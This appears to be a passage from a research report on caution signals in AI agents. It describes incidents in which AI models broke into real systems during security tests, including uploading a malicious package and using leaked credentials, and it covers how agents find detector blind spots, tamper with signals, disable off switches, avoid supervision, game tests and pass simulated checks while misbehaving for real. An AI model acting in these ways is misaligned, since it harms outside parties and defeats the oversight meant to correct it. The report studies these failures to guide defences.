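Adding fear raised the detection rate to 75.7 per cent, but it also raised the number of false alarms from zero to ten. The model's criterion for calling a building unsafe fell a long way, and its discrimination between safe and unsafe buildings did not improve. With happiness added, the model caught only one more unsafe building. Zhou could not make a matched comparison with sadness, because every dose of sadness made the model unreliable on the original photographs, so the effect might come from negative emotion in general rather than fear in particular.

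The apparent fall in discrimination (d′) from 1.52 to 1.03 after steering is uncertain. Before steering, the model made no false alarms, which would make z(F) minus infinity, so Zhou used a standard correction that adds half a case. But a model with a true false-alarm rate of 5 per cent would have about a 24 per cent chance of making no false alarms among 28 buildings. At that true rate, its d′ would be about 1.03, the same as after steering.

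The bottom row of the table shows a simpler method, which lowers the estimated probability at which the model rates a building red. Zhou argues that steering is better because it keeps more discrimination at the same number of red ratings. The advantage is three more detections and three fewer false alarms, which is weak evidence from such a small test.

The fear direction also seems to alter the model's reports rather than simply move a cut-off. Steering only while the model wrote its report reproduced 94 per cent of the gain in detections, compared with 6 per cent for steering only while it chose the rating, with the report unchanged. The steered and unsteered reports agreed on the type of construction for only 27 of the 65 buildings, and an inspector would not want a safety setting to change that description.

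Whether the extra caution is worthwhile depends on how common unsafe buildings are. Suppose the model inspects 1,000 buildings, of which only ten are unsafe. At the rates in Zhou's test, the model with fear would catch about five more unsafe buildings but also give a red rating to about 350 others. After an earthquake severe enough to leave most buildings unsafe, the same setting could save lives.

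### Models that took the real internet for a simulation

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during security tests. In each test, a model had to find a piece of secret text on a practice target. The testers told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

This was a distribution shift that the models mostly failed to recognise. In Wibowo and colleagues' terms, the transitions had changed, because commands that should have affected a practice machine now affected other people's systems. The agent with the mirrored camera could discover its shift only by moving, but these models had a lot of evidence of theirs before they did harm.

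In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library that most Python software comes from. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's live database. The model repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated. Anthropic later showed the output of each command to separate copies of the model, without the earlier conversation, and the copies judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly treated the evidence as real in its reasoning for only 1 per cent of its actions.

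The 79 per cent figure is only a detection rate. Measuring how well the copies distinguish real from simulated output would also require knowing how often they mistake simulated output for real. Still, the gap between 79 and 1 per cent shows that context strongly affected how the model interpreted the same evidence.

A better assessment of the evidence might not have been enough. Anthropic replayed the moment at which Mythos 5 committed to its plan and added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model stated that its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it took out-of-bounds actions about 45 per cent of the time either way. Other changes to the transcripts had larger effects:

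| Model | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | An unambiguous notice that the host was on the public internet | It never used the original upload route, but looked for a simulated one in 22% of replays |
| Mythos 5 | A reminder of the task's scope just before the next action | 90% stopped |
| Mythos 5 | The same reminder three turns earlier | 40% stopped |
| Opus 4.7 | A registration record showing a years-old business | 67% still acted against the target, compared with 69% before |
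| Opus 4.7 | A banner stating that access was not permitted | 23% still acted, nearly all of them only reading data |
| Opus 4.7 | A firm note from the operator prohibiting access | None acted |
| Internal research model | Permission to quit without penalty, given when its target went offline | All quit within four turns |

Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because its name nearly matched the fictional target's. The fourth model, an early version of Opus 4.6, had made its target unreachable and tried eight times to give up, but the command for ending the task did not work.

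### Which signal would have helped?

Anthropic did not test emotion steering in these replays, so its effect can only be inferred. A fear signal like Zhou's might have made Mythos 5 more likely to say its surroundings were real. But the replays suggest that the model could accept that they might be real and carry on anyway, so the signal would have had to affect its actions directly to make it more careful.

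A "going badly" alarm fits some of the incidents better. Opus 4.7 attacked its intended target for about 1,800 actions without success before it turned to the real company, and the research model looked elsewhere after its target disappeared. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues expect rule-breaking under pressure to be most likely late in long runs of repeated failure. Mythos 5 does not fit that pattern, since it chose its plan within the first 70 of nearly 1,900 actions. Subtracting the state might not have helped Opus 4.7 either, because the model believed it had permission.

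The models may also have had doubts that they did not express. An Anthropic tool that translates activations into written descriptions found signs that the environment was real at 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5's reasoning called it simulated, though these descriptions can contain fabrications. A second tool found words of uncertainty, such as "perhaps", represented at 11.6 per cent of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2 per cent in similar text. Treating these figures as hit and false-alarm rates gives a d′ of only about 0.2. A model that learned to control its own activations could make such signals even weaker.

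The most useful signal would probably have been a simple one, triggered when the agent first contacted a system that its task did not name. It could have paused the agent, repeated the limits of the task and offered a way to quit. It would have had to do this each time, because the reminder lost much of its effect within a few turns. The testers would also have had to list the permitted systems, which none of the four sets of instructions did. Cutting off internet access, as the testers had intended, would have been even simpler.

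An emotion-like signal should depend on the agent's actions rather than its explanations for them. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged about 1 per cent of actions because it accepted the model's reasoning that the targets were simulated. It flagged about 50 per cent when the reasoning was removed.

Training can also teach an agent when to stop. Anthropic built tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It left early versions of these tasks out of Mythos 5's final training, partly because it suspected that they made the model lazy, but now considers that a mistake. Anthropic later trained a half-trained version of Mythos 5 on a broader set of such tasks. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where 1 is best, this version's median score was 2, compared with 4 for the final Mythos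 5. In a simulated version of the security exercise, designed to provoke bad behaviour, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 33 per cent for the newer Mythos 5.1.

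## Could an agent manipulate its own caution signals?

A caution signal protects an agent only while it tracks the real danger. But if a high reading reduces the agent's reward or brings in an expert to take over, the agent gains from anything that lowers the reading, even if it doesn't make the agent safer. The agent can find such behavior by trial and error, without planning or intending to.

| What separates the reading from the danger | Example with the delivery robot | Evidence |
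|---|---|---|
| Training favours places where the detector fails | It prefers the one staircase that the detector misses | Observed in a video game |
| The agent tampers with the detector or its inputs | It covers the camera | Mostly argued, though coding agents have edited their own tests |
| An outer loop rewards the agent for changing its later data | It raises so many alarms that staff stop answering | Observed in simple simulations, though not with caution signals |
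| An outsider triggers or hides the signal | Somebody holds up a picture of stairs | Argued |

### Training can find a detector's blind spots

Suppose the robot can take three routes to the same office. Two are equally dangerous, but the fear detector misses the staircase on one of them because it is behind a glass door. Training subtracts five times the fear reading from the robot's reward.

| Route | Task reward | Chance of a fall | Fear reading | Reward after the penalty |
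|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past the open staircase | 3 | 2% | 0.30 | 1.5 |
| Past the staircase behind glass | 3 | 2% | 0.02 | 2.9 |
| The long way round | 2 | 0% | 0.02 | 1.9 |

The robot learns to go past the glass door. Without a detector, it would have split its trips between the two staircases, and the risk of a fall would have been the same. But its average fear reading is now 0.02 instead of 0.16, so an engineer who watched only the readings would conclude that the detector had made the robot safer. If the detector had responded to both staircases, the long way round would have scored highest. A takeover rule like SAGE's creates the same preference if the robot receives less reward when the expert is in control.

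Real falls could eventually correct the robot if they carried a penalty, but it has a 36 per cent chance of making 50 trips without falling.

A detector's rare mistakes matter more when the agent has many options. Suppose a detector misses 1 per cent of dangerous routes, and its misses are independent. If the agent can try 100 dangerous routes and settle on the one with the lowest reading, there is a 63 per cent chance that the detector misses at least one. Its accuracy on ordinary data is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy in the situations a trained agent ends up in.

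*Trial without Error* (Saunders et al., 2017) describes an experiment in which something like this happened. A person watched a new agent play an Atari game for about four and a half hours and blocked any action that was about to cause a catastrophe. A network called the Blocker then learned to imitate these decisions and took over. The agent lost reward whenever the Blocker blocked an action.

In Pong, a catastrophe meant moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen. The Blocker prevented every catastrophe, even when the researchers tested it on an agent trained to seek them out. In Road Runner, a catastrophe meant losing a life on the first level. The agent could gain from this, because dying at the right moment let it replay part of the level for extra points. The Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, and deaths were rare at first. After 16 million frames, the agent discovered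 that it could run along the top of the screen to the corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker didn't stop this, presumably because the position looked unlike its training examples, and the death rate climbed almost to that of an agent with no supervision.

The agent had no access to the Blocker's workings. It found the gap through random exploration and kept using it because doing so earned points. *RECREG* (2026) warns that if a safety filter wrongly lets unsafe actions through early in training, the agent may get stuck proposing them because they earn a high reward, unless the designer adds a correction.

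Researchers disagree about whether language models can shift the readings of alarms based on their activations, such as the emotion directions described earlier. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) reports that they can. In *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) found small but consistent control in only three of ten models.

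### Tampering with the signal

An agent can also interfere with the signal directly. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) recalls a 1954 experiment in which rats could press a button to stimulate the pleasure centre of their own brains. The rats kept pressing and forgot to eat and sleep. "Wireheading" means getting the reward signal without the outcomes that normally produce it. For a caution signal, the equivalent is switching the signal off while still in danger.

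In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) imagine a "delusion box" that lets an agent rewrite its observations before it receives them. They consider which of four idealised agents would use it.

| What the agent seeks | Does it use the box? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Yes | It can set its observed reward to the maximum |
| A goal that it recognises from its observations | Yes | It can produce those observations |
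| Correct predictions of its observations | Yes | It can make them easy to predict |
| Knowledge of the world | Not consistently | Invented observations teach it nothing about the world |

The reward-seeking agent doesn't have to be certain that the box exists. If it expects an average reward of r (between 0 and 1) without the box, it will start using the box by the time its confidence passes 1 / (2 − r). At r = 0.5, that is 67 per cent.

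An agent that loses reward when it is surprised is close to the case in the table's third row, because it can avoid surprise by staring at a blank wall. Curiosity is harder to satisfy with invented observations, but an agent that seeks only knowledge has little reason to be careful, except where an accident would stop it from learning.

Ring and Orseau also consider what happens if the environment can damage the agent's program. In a simplified case, the best reward-seeking agent with a delusion box behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive, because only damage to its program can end its perfect reward. Such an agent could look very cautious while protecting only itself. For example, a robot of this kind would keep away from stairs to avoid falling, but wouldn't care if someone else slipped on oil it had leaked there. These conclusions concern agents with unlimited computing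 power, and Ring and Orseau support most of them with informal arguments rather than full proofs.

Everitt and colleagues use causal diagrams to work out when an agent has a reason to tamper. Influencing something can help an agent get reward only if it lies on a chain of causes from one of the agent's actions to its reward. For a robot that loses reward when its fear reading rises, there are at least three such chains:

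intended: action → distance from the stairs → fear reading → reward

tampering with the detector: action → detector's settings → fear reading → reward

tampering with its inputs: action → what the camera shows → fear reading → reward

The agent has no reason to tamper unless the diagram has such a chain, and even then, whether it has a reason depends on the details.

One way to break the second chain is to have the agent score its plans with its current detector. Suppose the robot considers disabling the detector and then going past the open staircase. The disabled detector would read zero, making the trip worth 3. But the current detector reads 0.30 there, so the plan is worth only 1.5, and disabling the detector gains the robot nothing.

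The remedy has two versions, which differ in whether the agent takes into account that its reward function may change. Everitt and colleagues compare them in a small grid world where the agent should collect diamonds but has a faulty reward function that rewards it for collecting rocks. If the agent visits the user, the user corrects the fault. An ideal agent that anticipates this change avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks, while one that ignores future changes lets the user correct it and collects diamonds. If an engineer had set a robot's fear detector wrongly, the first design would give the robot a reason to avoid repairs. The second would allow repairs but give the robot no reason to protect the detector from accidents.

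For the third chain, Everitt and colleagues suggest basing reward on the agent's beliefs instead of its raw observations. A robot that covers its camera still believes that the stairs are there, so its fear stays high. This works only if the agent's model of the world is accurate and the reward function can interpret it. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* agrees that the model must be accurate, but adds that an agent without an accurate model has simpler problems than wireheading, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer.

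The results for both versions of the first remedy assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. Takeover signals break this assumption because a fear reading summons an expert. The robot might therefore still have an incentive to change the detector and so control when the expert comes.

Everitt and colleagues wrote that the agents of their time mostly lacked the ability to tamper seriously. Coding agents have since shown some of this ability. In experiments by Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues, models edited the tests that checked their work. The tests were not a source of reward, but a model that can edit its tests could probably edit a source of reward too.

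### Addiction as a parallel

Addiction may be a biological case of a learning signal that has come loose from the outcomes it normally tracks. Redish (2004), in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, starts from the theory that dopamine carries the prediction error, which falls to zero once an animal correctly expects a reward. Cocaine, however, raises dopamine directly. Redish therefore assumes that the drug adds an amount D to the error, which can then never fall below D:

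δ = the larger of (ordinary prediction error + D) and D

Suppose the drug also provides an ordinary reward of 1, D is 0.025 and the learning rate is 0.1. Without D, the estimated value of taking the drug would settle at 1. With D, each dose after the estimate reaches 1 adds 0.0025, so 400 more doses raise it to 2, although the reward is still 1. In Redish's simulations, the more often the agent had taken the drug, the more likely it was to choose it over other rewards. Higher costs also reduced its drug-taking less than its pursuit of natural rewards.

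The evidence for the model is mixed. As it predicts, rats that had learned to associate a sound and a light with cocaine released dopamine in response to both the signal and the drug. *Disordered gambling* calls tests in humans more equivocal and points out that the model implies only drugs can cause addiction, which makes gambling hard to explain. The model also predicts that an animal will link a new cue to a drug even if another cue already predicts that drug. A later model, in *Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit*, accounts for cases where the first cue blocks this learning. The later model also fits evidence that punishment deters animals early in drug use but not after long use. Redish thought it highly unlikely that real values grow without limit.

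In a robot, the equivalent would be an action that always registers as safer than expected, such as restarting the hazard sensor. The robot would value that action more each time, however little it improved safety. A better learning rule would correct this problem, but not wireheading. Redish's agent overestimates the drug's value, whereas a reward-seeking agent with a delusion box already predicts its reward correctly, so more accurate learning would only strengthen its preference for the box.

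### When an outer loop changes what pays

An outer loop can give an agent a reason to change its surroundings even if its own learning rule does not. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies systems whose outputs change the data they later receive. (It uses "shift" more broadly than Wibowo and colleagues do.) Such a system can improve its score by handling its data better or by making the data easier, though a short-sighted learner normally misses the second option.

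In one test, an agent plays a game against its own previous choice. Defecting always earns 0.5 more than cooperating, but having cooperated on the previous step adds 1 to the current reward. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step, while one that always defects earns −0.5. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor γ to zero, so only the present step's reward counts and the agent should defect.

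Agents without an outer loop almost always passed this test. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate even though γ was still zero. This happened even when the outer loop compared learners after every step. An agent that is cooperating now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so it is already receiving the benefit when the learners are compared. Ordinary Q-learning with γ = 0 learned the same correlation in three of five runs. Setting γ to zero therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent will behave short-sightedly.

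Cooperation is harmless in this game, but a second simulation shows how the same effect could do damage. A news recommender was scored on how well it predicted which articles users would click. Seeing an article made users more interested in its topic, and users who disliked the recommendations came back less often. Population-based training improved the recommender's accuracy, but users' interests also drifted further and the mix of users changed faster. At accuracies above 60 per cent, these changes were larger than in equally accurate recommenders without the outer loop.

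An outer loop could exploit a caution signal in a similar way. Suppose the outer loop copies whichever robot has had the fewest interventions from staff. One robot raises five alarms a day, and staff answer all of them. Another raises 50 on its first day, and staff answer them all and then mute it. After one day, the first robot has had five interventions and the second has had 50. After 30 days, the first has had 150 and the second still has 50, so the outer loop copies the second robot, which nobody is supervising.

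How strongly this applies to metalearning signals is uncertain. The outer loops in Krueger and colleagues' tests could select or change the agent's policy, whereas meta-gradients, for example, can adjust just a few settings. That leaves less room for manipulation, although a single setting, such as an alarm threshold, might be enough.

Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that each learner's changes benefit whichever learner comes next. This nearly eliminated the problem in the simple tests, except in some small populations, but did not work well in the news simulation.

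### Does an agent learn to avoid takeover?

A takeover interrupts the agent, and an agent that loses reward through interruptions may learn to avoid them. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, give the example of a warehouse robot that can sort boxes inside or fetch boxes from outside, which is the more important job. When it rains, somebody has to shut the robot down and carry it in. These interruptions give the robot a reason to stay inside and sort boxes, even on dry days.

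Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if it learns to act as though nobody will interrupt it again. Q-learning has this property, but a similar algorithm called Sarsa does not. They differ in how they value the next state:

Q-learning: target = r + γ × value of the best action in the next state

Sarsa: target = r + γ × value of the action actually taken in the next state

Suppose the delivery robot can enter a corridor where its best action is worth 10, but 80 per cent of the time an expert takes over and does something worth 2. With γ = 0.9 and no immediate reward, Q-learning gives entering the corridor a value of 9, while Sarsa gives it 3.24 on average. If another route is worth 5, the Sarsa robot takes it and so avoids the expert. Orseau and Armstrong correct this by having Sarsa learn from an action drawn from its own policy, even when the expert chose a different one.

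Their proofs for these algorithms depend on several conditions. The agent must be able to reach every state from every other, which rules out traps. It must keep trying every action in every state. Its learning rate must also shrink towards zero over time, which would not happen if a metalearning signal kept raising it after new surprises. Finally, the takeover mechanism cannot be fully reliable at first. One schedule that satisfies the proof makes it work on the nth visit to a state with probability

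1 − c / √n

where c is above 0 and at most 1. With c = 0.1, the takeover works 90 per cent of the time on the first visit and 99 per cent on the hundredth. A 10 per cent failure rate may be acceptable in a warehouse, but not at the top of a staircase. The guarantee is therefore missing where a takeover matters most. Orseau and Armstrong also leave open whether algorithms that search directly for a good policy, a group that includes PPO, can easily be made safe in this sense.

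In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) tested four learners in two small grid worlds. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent unless it first disables its off switch. In the other, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, but its later actions become largely random.

| Learner | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
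| Sarsa, learning from its intended actions | No | Yes |
| Sarsa, learning from the actions carried out | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

Each learner passed one test and failed the other. Learners that ignore interference with their actions accept being stopped, but they also ignore damage to themselves. A designer can get both right by treating the whisky's effects as part of the environment and the supervisor's effects as interference, but has to know in advance which effects to treat as interference.

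In another test, a supervisor checked the agent's behavior in a simulation before letting it do the real task. In both the simulation and reality, exploiting a flaw in the task earned 1 more reward than completing it properly. If the agent exploited the flaw in the simulation, the supervisor aborted the real task. In all 100 training runs, the evolution strategy learned to behave properly in the simulation and exploit the flaw in reality. Q-learning tried to exploit the flaw in both, so it earned less reward, but the supervisor consistently caught it and the flaw was obvious.

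Many outer loops, such as evolution strategies, select policies by their total reward. A robot might therefore ignore takeovers when trained with Q-learning alone, but learn to avoid them when such an outer loop is added.

### Signals that outsiders can set off

Designers can restrict who may use an off switch. Orseau and Armstrong mention a digitally signed message, for example. A fear detector is harder to protect because its inputs come from the surroundings, which other people can change. Somebody could stop the robot with a picture of stairs, or endanger it by covering a warning light. A robot that ignores takeovers when it learns would be especially easy to disrupt, because it would keep returning to a corridor where someone stops it.

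None of the experiments in this section included such an outsider. FNI-RL's adversary comes closest, but it raises the driving agent's fear by making the imagined traffic more dangerous, so the fear is justified.

A second sensor can reduce either false alarms or missed dangers, depending on how the engineer combines the two sensors' readings. Suppose an outsider has a 10 per cent chance of fooling each sensor, independently of the other.

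| Rule | Chance of causing a false stop | Chance of hiding a real danger |
|---|---|---|
| Stop if either sensor reports danger | 19% | 1% |
| Stop only if both do | 1% | 19% |

The first rule is better near a staircase because the robot can recover from an unnecessary stop, but the second could be safer on a level crossing, where stopping may be fatal.

### How well do the remedies work?

| Remedy | Blind spots | Tampering | Outer loop | Outsiders |
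|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train the detector on separate data | Gaps remain | Stops the agent from training the detector | Little effect | Little effect |
| Block gradients through the detector | Makes gaps slower to find | Stops only changes made through gradients | Little effect | No effect |
| Keep the detector out of reach | No effect | Protects its settings but not its inputs | Little effect | Protects its settings but not its inputs |
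| Audit readings against real outcomes | Can find them | Can detect it with independent sensors | Can detect it over a long enough period | Can detect it, often after the event |

Training the detector on separate data means using examples that the agent did not choose or label, such as recordings of other robots. The agent then cannot make the detector more lenient through its training data, but it can still find situations that the examples don't cover. The Road Runner Blocker was trained on a person's decisions, and the researchers set its threshold aiming to catch every catastrophe in the training data, but it still failed millions of frames later. People therefore have to keep adding examples from the situations the agent now encounters.

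Gradients show how a small change in each of a network's weights would change the result. If the detector and the policy belong to one network, training can use gradients to lower the fear reading directly, even by altering the detector. Blocking these gradients is easy and worth doing. But the Road Runner agent found its gap without the Blocker's gradients, and evolution strategies and population-based selection can also work without them.

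Engineers can try to prevent an agent from tampering with the detector by running it on separate hardware or encrypting it. Everitt and colleagues do not expect such barriers to hold indefinitely as agents become more capable. Barriers can also fail by accident, as in the security tests where a configuration error left Anthropic's models connected to the internet. Even if the barriers hold, a robot can still influence the detector's output by choosing where to point the camera.

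An audit can find a blind spot directly because it compares low readings with what happened. After the Road Runner failure, Saunders and colleagues watched videos of the agent, spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the Blocker's training data and trained it again. Deaths fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

An audit has to include trips with low readings, because an auditor who checks only the alarms will miss the dangers that the detector misses. On the route past the glass door, where 2 per cent of trips end in a fall, an auditor would need to check about 150 trips for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a fall. If the risk were 1 in 10,000, it would take about 30,000 trips. An audit that relies on real accidents is no help against a mistake that must never happen. For those dangers, engineers would have to count near misses or test the detector with staged hazards that cannot hurt anyone.

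Audit results can become another signal for the agent to manipulate. If engineers select robots by their audit results, they may get robots that behave well only under audit conditions, like the evolution strategy that passed its simulated check. Engineers can use some audits to improve the detector, but they should keep others out of training and selection.
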